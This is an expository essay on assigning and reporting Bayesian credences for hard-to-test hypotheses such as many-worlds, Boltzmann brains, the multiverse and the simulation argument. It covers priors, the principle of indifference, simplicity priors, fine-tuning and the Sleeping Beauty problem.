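# Assigning and reporting probabilities for hard-to-test hypotheses such as many-worlds and Boltzmann brains

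## Credences, Bayes' rule and what makes a hypothesis hard to test

Some claims about the physical world are hard to test because people would see the same or nearly the same things whether the claims were true or false. One well-known example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says that every measurement splits the world into branches and that each possible outcome occurs in one of them. Another comes from models of the far future of the universe. On some of these models, most beings with experiences like ours are Boltzmann brains, brief accidental arrangements of matter with false memories. Physicists and philosophers take both claims seriously and disagree about how probable they are. The usual tools for assigning such probabilities come from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how confident a person should be and how evidence should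 change that confidence. Several of these tools are difficult to apply to hard-to-test claims.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two main rules for credences. Probabilism requires them to obey the laws of probability: none is negative, and if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, the credences in them add up to 1. Conditionalization requires a person who receives evidence to set their credence to zero in every possibility the evidence excludes, and to scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

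The credence before the evidence is the *prior* and the credence after it is the *posterior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the hypothesis is true. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, conditionalization leads to Bayes' rule. Its most convenient form uses odds, meaning the ratio of one credence to the other:

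posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

The vertical bar reads "given". The *Bayes factor*, the last term, is the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Lopez's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* gives the example of a medical test. One percent of the population has a condition, 80 percent of those who have it test positive, and 10 percent of everyone tested gets a positive result. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the condition and 8 of those test positive. There are 100 positives in all, so the other 92 come from the 990 healthy people, a false positive rate of about 9.3 percent. Before the test, a patient's odds of having the condition are 1 to 99. The Bayes factor of a positive result is 0.80 divided by 0.093, or about 8.6. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives odds of 8.6 to 99, or a posterior probability of 0.08.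 The positive result makes the condition eight times more probable, but the patient is still very probably healthy because the prior was so low.

Now suppose the test comes out positive for 80 percent of people whether they are sick or healthy. The Bayes factor is 0.80 divided by 0.80, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Even a thousand repetitions would leave them there, because each result multiplies the odds by 1. Evidence never changes the odds between two hypotheses that give it equal probability, so a person who was twice as confident in one as in the other should remain so. Both credences can still rise if a third hypothesis, which made the evidence less probable, loses credence.

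The solar eclipse of 1919 shows the opposite case. General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by a definite amount. Newtonian physics predicts half as much bending, or none if gravity doesn't act on light. The observations fitted Einstein's figure. As Lopez points out, the likelihoods here are hard to quantify, but someone who began undecided needs to know only that one is much larger than the other.

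### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

One standard argument for probabilism is based on betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to 1.05. If credences set the prices people will pay for bets, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument also needs a second result, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that people often neglect this part. Without it, people who obey the rules might face sure losses too, and obeying them would bring no advantage.

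The betting argument seems strained for claims like many-worlds, since it is hard to see who could settle the bet. Its defenders can answer that a credence is the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. In 1998 James Joyce published a different argument that doesn't involve money. He treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and measures how far off the estimate is. Suppose we use squared errors, and the same person has credences of 0.75 in the claim and 0.30 in its negation. If the claim is true, the total error is 0.1525, while credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, would have had a total error of 0.15125. If the claim is false, the totals are 1.0525 and 1.05125. The second pair is slightly closer to the truth either way. This argument seems better suited to hard-to-test claims, because it requires only that the claim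 be true or false, not that anyone find out which.

Both arguments constrain only how a person's credences fit together. Someone with credence 0.9 in many-worlds and 0.1 in its falsity meets the constraints, and so does someone with the two numbers swapped. Deciding where the prior should come from is a separate, hard problem.

### Credence, chance and frequency

"Probability" also has meanings that don't involve anyone's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical probability that things in the world have regardless of what anyone thinks. The physical kind is called *chance*. For example, a radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. A *frequency* is the share of actual cases in which something happens. Out of a million radium atoms, about 400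 will decay in that year.

Credence and chance can differ widely. A proposed law of nature may be improbable on present evidence even though, as a matter of physics, its chance of being true is 1. So a credence of 0.3 in many-worlds does not mean that a random process determined whether the world would branch, or that 30 percent of universes branch. Quantum mechanics does assign chances to events, such as a one-in-three chance that a particular detector clicks. A physicist can be almost certain of that figure and very unsure whether many-worlds correctly explains it.

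People can often use frequencies to work out what their credences should be. The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the example of someone who habitually concludes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome. Ramsey thought that this person's best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. The medical patient can use the same kind of proportion. For many-worlds, nobody has a sample of universes from which to calculate one, which also makes it hard to check afterwards whether a stated credence was a good one.

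### Three hypotheses

Hugh Everett developed *many-worlds* as a graduate student at Princeton and published it in 1957. It holds that when a quantum measurement has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in its own branch with a version of the observer who sees only that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes a single quantum state of the whole universe that always evolves by Schrödinger's equation. Each branch has a *branch weight*, the squared amplitude that quantum mechanics attaches to it, which equals the outcome's probability under the Born rule, the standard rule for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics. The main rivals keep a single world. In collapse theories, the quantum state jumps to one outcome at some point. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and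 the quantum wave guides them.

The *cosmological multiverse* is a separate idea despite its similar name. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes it as a region of space and time so vast that the laws of physics differ between its parts, which are expanding bubbles with their own "constants of nature". It might explain the cosmological constant, which physicists widely believe causes the universe's expansion to accelerate. The measured value is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than theory would suggest. If enough bubbles exist, a few will have values that small, and galaxies can form only in bubbles where the value is small. No experiment has verified the multiverse or the string theory it relies on, although much of the underlying physics of gravity and quantum mechanics is well established.

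A *Boltzmann brain* is a conscious configuration of matter that forms by random fluctuation and has false memories. An accelerating universe eventually becomes empty, but its empty space keeps a tiny temperature, and anything with a temperature fluctuates. Given enough time, in Janssen's example, a brain will appear that believes it has just eaten a sandwich, and it will very probably vanish almost at once. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, gives two conditions for the problem: the universe lasts for an extraordinarily long time, and its fluctuations can produce conscious observers. If the universe lasts long enough relative to the rate at which Boltzmann brains form, they vastly outnumber *ordinary observers*, whose experiences have a reliable connection to their surroundings. The claim that most observers are Boltzmann brains is about the universe, while the claim that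 the person now reading is one of them is about that person's place in it, and evidence about one's own place raises separate difficulties.

### Three ways of being hard to test

A hypothesis can be hard to test because its rivals predict the same data. Philosophers of science call such rivals empirically equivalent. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, distinguishes ties that later evidence can break from ties that no evidence could. The particle and wave theories of light, rivals from the seventeenth century, were tied in the first way, and it took almost a hundred years before an experiment decided between them. Tulodziecki says that at least some interpretations of quantum mechanics are "arguably" tied permanently. The usual example is many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, which yield the same statistics on the standard assumption about where the Bohmian particles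 start. The Bayes factor between them is then 1 for every result that anyone could obtain, so no result changes the odds.

Equivalence of this sort is easy to achieve, though. As Tulodziecki notes, a sufficiently elaborate story about a faked moon landing also fits the photographs and the lunar samples, but that does not make it a serious rival. In Bayesian terms, the hoax theorist gets a high likelihood by adding assumptions, and each assumption that does not follow from the others lowers the prior. Two hypotheses can therefore fit the data equally well but deserve different credences.

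In other cases the predictions differ, but the decisive test is not practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on many-worlds, many-worlds and collapse theories disagree in principle about some experiments. Janssen's claim that the interpretations of quantum mechanics agree about all experiments is therefore fair only for ordinary measurements. A collapse is a physical event that removes the other outcomes, so if someone could completely undo a measurement, including the changes to the detector, the result would depend on whether a collapse had occurred. No foreseeable technology could do this. But we can already work out which result would raise the credence in many-worlds and which would lower it, which we couldn't do if the predictions were identical.

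The multiverse fits neither description neatly. Nobody can visit another bubble, but we have some indirect evidence. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the cosmological constant were much larger than one part in 10¹¹⁸ of its natural scale. Eleven years later, astronomers found a value about a hundred times below that limit. To count this in favor of the multiverse, we need a likelihood, which depends on assuming that our bubble is typical of those that contain galaxies.

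Boltzmann brains raise a third difficulty, which is that the hypothesis, if true, would discredit the evidence for it. Huggett and Wüthrich (2012), in *Emergent Spacetime and Empirical (In)coherence*, follow the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett in calling a theory empirically incoherent if its truth would undermine our empirical justification for believing it. They were concerned with theories of quantum gravity that have no space or time at the basic level, and so apparently nowhere for a measuring instrument to be, but they think such theories can generally overcome this problem. The problem is sharper for a universe full of Boltzmann brains. The case for such a universe rests on telescope data and remembered physics, and if the case is right, nearly everyone who seems to have those data and memories has them by accident. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable" and would reject them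 for that reason, while *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) defends the view that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. But Bayes' rule starts from evidence that a person really has, which is in doubt here, and looking again does not obviously help because the second observation might also be a fluctuation.

Arguments can change people's minds about hypotheses that experiments can't settle. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) worked through a dispute without using new data. One of them holds that an external physical world is fundamental and the other that first-person states are, and a central test was whether the second view can resolve the Boltzmann brain problem. They agreed to count the exercise a success only if the critic conceded that new arguments answered an objection, or the advocate conceded that the theory needed new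 resources or revision. Bayes' rule in its standard form can't represent this kind of learning, because it assumes a reasoner who already gives credence 1 to every logical truth and so can't learn anything from a proof. Lopez lists this among the main objections to the Bayesian approach. The objection matters more than usual for hard-to-test hypotheses, because people probably change their credences in them mostly in response to arguments.

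Anyone giving an opinion on such a hypothesis has to decide what credence to hold when the data do little or nothing to separate the rivals, and whether to report it as a percentage, a range, or a word such as "unlikely". The patient's 8 percent is based on counts of people who took a test. Someone could also assign 8 percent to the multiverse, and a reader couldn't tell from the figure alone that no such counts supported it.

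## Where a prior comes from when there is no track record

People who start with very different priors can reach nearly the same credence if they share enough evidence. Suppose Ann's prior odds for a hypothesis over its only rival are 1 to 9, and Ben's are 9 to 1. If each observation is twice as probable on the hypothesis as on the rival, it doubles both people's odds. After 20 observations the odds have grown about a millionfold, and both credences are above 0.9999. But if each observation is equally probable on both hypotheses (a Bayes factor of 1), Ann's credence stays at 0.1 and Ben's at 0.9 however many observations they share.

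### When evidence washes out priors

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this kind of convergence. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, two people who watch the same endless stream of data will almost certainly come to give nearly the same probabilities to everything still to come, provided neither began by giving zero probability to something the other thought possible. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) treats this condition as a serious restriction, because people can count on converging only if they already share substantive assumptions about the world.

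The theorem has a more basic limit for hard-to-test hypotheses, because it applies only to forecasts of data. If Ann favors Bohmian mechanics and Ben favors many-worlds, they already make the same forecasts, so more data won't settle their disagreement. It therefore matters a great deal where their priors came from.

### Equal credence and how possibilities are divided

The oldest way to set a prior without a track record is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them over the others. Pierre-Simon Laplace built a theory of probability on it two centuries ago. It works well in simple cases. If you know only that a prize is behind one of three doors, a credence of 1/3 in each seems right.

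Indifference can give conflicting probabilities for the same event when there are several reasonable ways to divide up the possibilities. In *Indifference*, a chapter of a 1989 book, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 centimeters long. Indifference about length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's edge is 1 centimeter or less, since that is half the range of lengths. But the faces have areas up to 4 square centimeters, and a cube with a 1-centimeter edge has a face of 1 square centimeter, so indifference about area gives 1/4. Volumes run up to 8 cubic centimeters, so indifference about volume gives 1/8. Nothing we know about the factory favors length over area or volume.

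Many-worlds raises the same difficulty. If the possibilities are "many-worlds" and "something else", the principle of indifference gives many-worlds a prior of 1/2. If "something else" is split into five rivals (Bohmian mechanics, three kinds of collapse theory, and the view that the quantum state describes only an observer's information), the prior falls to 1/6. Many-worlds can be subdivided too, because it comes in several formulations, as *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes 2026) points out. Counting three formulations against the same five rivals raises the prior to 3/8. The probability theorist Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people who are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about its subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities depending on which they use.

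How we divide the possibilities can even determine whether we learn from experience. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work. Suppose each of three objects either has or lacks some property, so there are eight possible arrangements. If we give each arrangement a credence of 1/8, finding that the first object has the property leaves our credence that the third has it at 1/2. Suppose we instead group the arrangements by how many objects have the property (none, one, two or three), give each group a credence of 1/4, and split that equally among its arrangements. Then the same finding raises our credence about the third object from 1/2 to 2/3. Carnap preferred this second prior, although infinitely many others also allow learning.

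Defenders of indifference have tried to say which division is correct. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed assigning the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge, and so looking for an answer that stays the same when we restate the problem in an equivalent form. Sometimes exactly one answer does, but often the problem as stated doesn't settle which restatements are equivalent. The philosopher Adam Elga tried to derive equal credences for a special case, a person who can't tell which of several identical observers they are. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that the derivation is circular, but they still consider equal credences a very reasonable assumption when there is no reason for unequal ones.

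The principle also has successes. Van Fraassen discusses an eighteenth-century problem about dropping a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines spaced two needle lengths apart. If we are indifferent about where the needle lands and at what angle, the probability that it crosses a line is 1/π, or about 0.32, and experiments agree closely. *An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* proposes that such successes depend on facts about the world, and concludes that symmetry alone never has to constrain even a starting credence. Particle physics supports this view. Photons and electrons follow different statistical rules, which correspond to different ways of dividing up the same alternatives, and physicists couldn't have worked out by pure reasoning which rule applied to which particle.

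We have long experience with needles and dice, but none with universes in which different interpretations of quantum mechanics are true. Adlam and Barandes argue that if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, there is no 43 percent probability of anything until someone picks a marble by a process that is blind to color. They use this argument against assigning probabilities to branches, but it seems to apply equally to a prior over interpretations, since no such process picked the true one. A Bayesian can fairly reply that a credence, unlike a chance, needs no such process. But this reply doesn't determine whether we should divide the interpretations into two, six or eight.

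### A near-50 percent figure for the simulation argument

How the possibilities are divided determines the result of a well-known calculation about whether we live in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the underlying argument in 2003. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) argues that at least one of three propositions is true: humans will very probably go extinct before they reach a "posthuman" stage; posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their ancestors; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He reasons that if such civilizations exist and run many simulations, simulated people will vastly outnumber the rest, and we have no obvious way to tell that we aren't among them.

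Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combined the first two propositions into one "physical hypothesis", that nobody ever makes such simulations, because both lead to that outcome. The rival hypothesis is that civilizations do make them, so there is one unsimulated "base" reality and some number N of simulated ones. Kipping gave the two hypotheses equal priors. The only evidence is that we exist as conscious beings in some kind of reality, which has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and each hypothesis keeps its credence of 1/2.

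On the physical hypothesis, we are certainly in base reality. On the simulation hypothesis, our probability of being there is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives:

P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/[2(N + 1)]

With 999 simulated realities, the probability that we are simulated is 49.95 percent. It gets closer to 50 percent as the number of simulated realities grows but never reaches it. Kipping then took into account that we have not made any such simulations ourselves, which is certain under the physical hypothesis and slightly less than certain under the simulation hypothesis. If each civilization that makes simulations makes ten, the Bayes factor is about 0.9 and the probability that we are simulated falls to about 47 percent.

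So nearly all of the 50 percent comes from the prior. If Kipping had kept Bostrom's three propositions separate and given them equal credence, the answer would have been just under 33 percent. It isn't clear why two propositions should share a single portion of credence because they lead to the same outcome. Two dice can total 7 in six ways and 12 in only one, so 7 is six times as likely, even though all six ways give the same total. Kipping also calls one half the most generous probability anyone can assign to our being simulated, but that holds only if the prior for the simulation hypothesis can't exceed 1/2. Someone who starts at 0.8 ends just below 0.8. Kipping does acknowledge that even odds could be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, since it is the more complex of the two hypotheses.

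*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites work from 2005 in which Bostrom put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, reads Bostrom's original paper as implying a credence of roughly 1/3 that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, but presents a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not.

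Thomas asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people we should expect if we are *not* simulated. For example, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that our descendants will run simulations containing a billion people like us for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is then a million to one, even though there will probably be no simulations. Thomas proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio, assuming that we should consider ourselves equally likely to be any of the people in our situation and that we have little other relevant evidence.

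The two calculations conflict because they start from different credences. If we learned for certain that we are in base reality, Kipping's formula with a billion simulated realities would require us, by Bayes' rule, to lower our credence that anyone ever makes simulations from 1/2 to about one in a billion. Thomas's argument starts from this same credence, conditional on our being in base reality, but sets it much higher, at one in a thousand in the example. Ordinary knowledge about computers seems to bear more directly on Thomas's question than on Kipping's, and it is hard to see how it could support a figure as low as one in a billion. Kipping's even prior therefore looks much less neutral than it did at first.

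Thomas's starting point also helps with an objection in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (Birch, 2012). Birch objects that people who make the simulation argument trust our evidence about the physical limits of computers while setting aside our evidence that, for instance, we have real physical hands. If we are simulated, what we know about computers may be true only inside the simulation. But Thomas uses this knowledge only on the supposition that we are not simulated, in which case we can take it at face value.

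### Simplicity and the universal prior

Among hypotheses that fit the data, scientists usually give more credence to simpler ones. If they gave every such hypothesis equal credence, they couldn't use the data to predict new cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider rules that assign one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. Suppose we have seen the outputs for three inputs. About 288 quintillion rules fit what we have seen, and for any new input, exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible output. Someone who began with equal credence in every rule has therefore learned nothing about the remaining outputs. We can't use past success to choose a different prior, because learning which priors succeed also requires a prior.

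In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make the preference for simplicity precise. We write each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and give it a weight of

2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 10 bits fewer than its rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor. This *universal prior* gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can represent, so it rules none of them out in advance.

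However, program length depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language hypothesis A takes 500 bits and hypothesis B takes 510, so A is favored by 1,024 to 1. A second language has a short built-in command for part of B, so B takes only 490 bits there while A still takes 500. B is now favored by 1,024 to 1. Shortening B by 20 bits has multiplied the odds in its favor by 2²⁰, or about a million. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any prior can look like a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen language.

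This may not matter much for a hypothesis that makes distinctive predictions. Ann and Ben's 20 observations, each with a Bayes factor of 2, would cancel a 20-bit difference. But if every observation has a Bayes factor of 1, the millionfold difference never goes away. Two people who both follow the universal prior could therefore disagree permanently about many-worlds because they measured simplicity in different languages.

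Ebtekar and colleagues propose to settle the choice of language by giving the computer access to all the information the reasoner already has, which they call an information vantage point. A hypothesis is then simple if a short instruction can retrieve it. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the phrase "Text of Hamlet" is enough to retrieve it for someone who knows where to find a copy. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this method only if its code contains additional information about the data.

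This result strongly supports using the method to make predictions, and the approach has also been applied to Boltzmann brains. The result helps less in choosing between rival interpretations of quantum mechanics. Theories that give the same probabilities to the data predict equally well, so a guarantee of predictive success doesn't favor one over another. Physicists have also written textbooks about all the main interpretations, so a short instruction could retrieve any of them. That would seem to bring us back to roughly equal credence in each named theory.

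No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because that would require a general method for telling whether a program will ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. People would have to use an approximation, but according to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, different computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge as evidence comes in. A physicist who quotes a prior for many-worlds "based on simplicity" is therefore making an informal judgment about which ideas are simple.

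### Whether simplicity counts laws or worlds

Many-worlds looks very simple if we count its laws and very extravagant if we count its branches. It needs the Schrödinger equation and a starting state for the universe. Bohmian mechanics also needs a rule for how the quantum wave guides the particles, while a collapse theory needs a rule for when and how collapses happen. Adlam and Barandes reject many-worlds, but they report that Everett and the philosopher David Wallace both claimed this lack of extra machinery as an advantage. The huge number of branches adds nothing to the length of a program that generates them, since a short program can have an enormous output.

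One might object that the program should single out what we have observed, not just include it somewhere in its output. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss a similar case, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, but directions to one book are generally about as long as the book. Similarly, a program that generates every branch must also specify which one is ours. After 1,000 measurements, each with two equally weighted outcomes, this takes 1,000 bits.

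But a collapse theory also needs 1,000 bits, to specify how its random collapses turned out. These cancel the bits many-worlds needs to locate a branch, so many-worlds keeps the advantage of simpler laws. This assumes that locating a branch takes more bits the smaller its weight is, as the Born rule would suggest. Adlam and Barandes argue that many-worlds has no legitimate way to obtain the Born rule. If its defenders have to add the rule as a further law, the bits needed to state it offset some or all of that advantage.

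If we count worlds instead, many-worlds does very badly. Under the traditional version of Occam's razor, we should not multiply entities beyond necessity, and many-worlds multiplies them more than any other theory. Defenders can answer that astronomers did not resist the discovery of billions of galaxies on grounds of simplicity, because galaxies are more of the same kind of thing and obey the same laws. A critic may reply that astronomers can see the galaxies. The number of branches also has no precise value, which Adlam and Barandes say advocates of many-worlds readily admit, so a prior that applied a fixed penalty for each world would have no definite value either.

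Counting laws therefore seems the more workable standard, although its results still depend on the language in which the laws are written. The rules of probability don't require anyone to adopt it, so a person who finds unobservable worlds implausible in themselves can consistently give many-worlds a very low prior.

### Theories with adjustable constants

Bayes' rule does contain one preference for simplicity that nobody has to add by hand. It applies to theories with adjustable constants, meaning numbers that the theory leaves open. To find the likelihood of such a theory, we work out how probable the evidence would be for each possible value of the constant, and average these probabilities, weighting each value by our prior credence in it:

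P(E|T) = Σ P(E|T, value) × P(value|T)

If a theory has an adjustable parameter with 100 equally credible settings, only one of which produces the observed result, it is at a disadvantage against a rival that has no adjustable parameter and predicts the result with certainty. At its best setting the first theory fits as well as the rival, but its likelihood averaged over all the settings is only 1/100, so the result favors the rival by a factor of 100. A flexible theory spreads its probability over many possible results, which leaves less for the one that occurs.

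Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, applies this to a falling object. One law says that the distance it falls depends on the time and the square of the time. Another adds a term for the cube of the time, with an extra adjustable constant, so it can always fit the measurements at least as well. Fowlie calculated how well each law predicted four measurements in turn. The simpler law did better by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, which multiply to a Bayes factor of roughly 120. The third factor was the largest because the first two measurements had nearly fixed the simpler law's two constants, making its prediction sharp while the other law's was still vague.

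The size of the penalty depends on the prior for the extra constant. Fowlie's figure of 120 comes from a prior that allows large values, with a spread of 50 meters per second cubed. That prior might suit a sheet of paper that flutters as it falls. If the extra constant represented a slow change in the strength of gravity, we would expect it to be far smaller than 1. The two laws would then make almost the same predictions, so the Bayes factor would be close to 1. Averaging also cannot distinguish many-worlds from Bohmian mechanics where they give every result the same probability.

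Physicists use similar reasoning about the constants of nature. They call a theory fine-tuned if it fits the data only when its constants lie in an extremely narrow range, and some take fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse. Fowlie compares two simplified models of the mass of the Z boson, a particle with a mass of about 100 GeV. In the first, the square of the mass equals the square of an unknown constant. In the second, it is the difference between two huge numbers, one set by the unknown constant and the other by the Planck scale, which is about 10¹⁸ GeV. These two numbers must cancel to about one part in 10³² to give the observed mass. Fowlie assigns the unknown constant the same prior in both models, with credence spread evenly over its orders of magnitude, and finds that the observed mass favors the first model by a factor of about 10³².

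Some physicists think calculations like this are meaningless. James Wells argues that a fine-tuning argument assumes some random process selected the constants. If there is only one universe and its constants are "just so", he says, nobody can call their values improbable. Sabine Hossenfelder objects that a probability distribution over constants adds unnecessary structure to a theory, and that we should remove it by Occam's razor. Fowlie answers that both mistake credences for chances. A computer program that prints the 10,000th binary digit of pi involves no randomness, but a person who doesn't know the digit can reasonably have a credence of 1/2 that it will be 1. The probabilities in a fine-tuning argument likewise describe our uncertainty about the constants and add nothing to the theory.

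Fowlie seems to be right about this, but an argument that needs only credences still depends on which credences are used. Spreading them evenly over orders of magnitude is a choice, like measuring cubes by length or by volume. Fowlie therefore tried other priors. One removed the preference for the first model by favoring large values of the constant, but only because both models then predicted a mass close to the Planck scale, which is badly wrong. To favor the fine-tuned model, a prior had to put almost all its credence in a tiny range around the value that gives the right answer. So the conclusion depends much less on the prior than the answer about the cubes does.

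Hossenfelder has another objection that is harder to dismiss. The Bayes factor leaves out how plausible each theory was to begin with, and she sees no reason to assume in advance that less finely tuned theories are more likely to be true. Fowlie agrees that someone could consider the first model 10³² times less plausible at the start, which would cancel the evidence. Probably few people would hold such an extreme prior, but whatever prior they hold, they would need to defend it with something other than the mass of the Z boson.

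### Writing the prior down

These examples give some support for stating a prior explicitly, even when it is little more than a guess. Fowlie could vary the prior and test how much the result depended on it only because it was a definite formula. Kipping states that the two hypotheses start with equal credence, so a reader who would rather keep Bostrom's three propositions separate can replace 1/2 with 1/3 and quickly redo the calculation. The reader could not do this if the paper had said only that we are "about as likely as not" to be simulated.

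Explicit priors also help people find out what they disagree about. If Ann has a credence of 0.1 in many-worlds and Ben has 0.9, they may assume that one of them has misunderstood the physics. Once they write down their reasons, they may discover that Ann favors theories with fewer worlds, while Ben favors theories with fewer laws. They can then argue about whether the number of worlds should matter, instead of discussing experiments that many-worlds and its rival predict equally well.

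The main objection is that a number can hide an arbitrary choice, especially when people quote it without the reasoning behind it. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* covered Kipping's work under a headline that put the chances at "about 50–50". The article explained that Kipping had reduced three propositions to two, but anyone who read only the headline would naturally take the figure for a finding. Bostrom now assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and usually doesn't give a number, partly because it "could convey a false sense of precision".

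An author who withholds the number still makes an arbitrary choice. To call the probability substantial, Bostrom also had to divide credence among the three propositions, and without a number, readers have less information for challenging his division. A prior of 1/6 for many-worlds is easy to misread on its own, but if its author also lists the six interpretations, a critic can at least point out that three of them are versions of the same idea.

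## Evidence about one's own place in a large universe

People with the same priors can still disagree about what the evidence shows if the universe may be so large that many observers make the same observation. Suppose astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe and find a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The true temperature is 2.7 degrees according to one theory and 3.1 according to a rival. If there are only a few astronomers, the measurement strongly favors the first theory. But in a vast enough universe, some astronomers with faulty instruments will read 2.7 degrees even if the rival is true. The probability that somebody gets this reading is then close to 1 on both theories, so the Bayes factor is about 1 and the measurement seems to favor neither theory.

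Nearly all astronomers get the reading if the first theory is true, but very few do if the rival is. To use that difference, we need a probability that *we* would be among them. *Typicality Defended* (Page 2007) describes a universe in which one region contains an observer who sees D₁, and each of 999 other regions contains an observer who sees D₂. Physics gives a probability of 1 that someone sees D₁ and a probability of 1 that someone sees D₂. These add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of what a single observer will see, since no observer can see both. Page thinks it reasonable for an observer to expect D₁ with probability 0.001 and D₂ with probability 0.999. These numbers assume that the observer is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 regions, which the physics doesn't tell us. Evidence about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world as a whole is like, is called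 *self-locating evidence*. Philosophers disagree about which extra assumption it requires.

### Sleeping Beauty

Much of the disagreement concerns a puzzle that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought to wide attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and give her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes and can't tell which day it is, what should her credence in heads be?

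The argument for 1/2 is that she has learned nothing since Sunday, when her credence in heads was 1/2. She knew then that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed. Waking therefore has probability 1 on both heads and tails, so the Bayes factor is 1. The philosopher David Lewis defended this answer, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends it again.

The simplest argument for 1/3 is to count wakings. If the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times, they will wake Beauty about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails, so a third of the wakings follow heads. Elga gave another argument that doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, so she should give tails-and-Monday the same credence as tails-and-Tuesday. The researchers could also wait until Monday night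 to toss the coin, since they wake her on Monday either way. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because nobody would have tossed the fair coin yet. So heads-and-Monday must have the same credence as tails-and-Monday, which makes the credence in each of the three possibilities 1/3.

People who answer 1/2 have trouble with the second step, when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Lewis's view gives 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to each of the tails possibilities. When Beauty excludes tails-and-Tuesday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both standard views and proposes a hybrid on which her credence is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. This avoids the strange prediction about the coin but appears to break the rule of conditionalization.

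The 1/3 answer has its own difficulty, which is explaining why Beauty's credence changes at all. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* objects that if waking lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, Bayes' rule seems to imply that heads doesn't guarantee a waking, even though the experiment guarantees one. Elga accepted that Beauty gets no new information about the world. In his view, her credence changes because what day it is has become relevant to how the coin landed, whereas on Sunday it was irrelevant.

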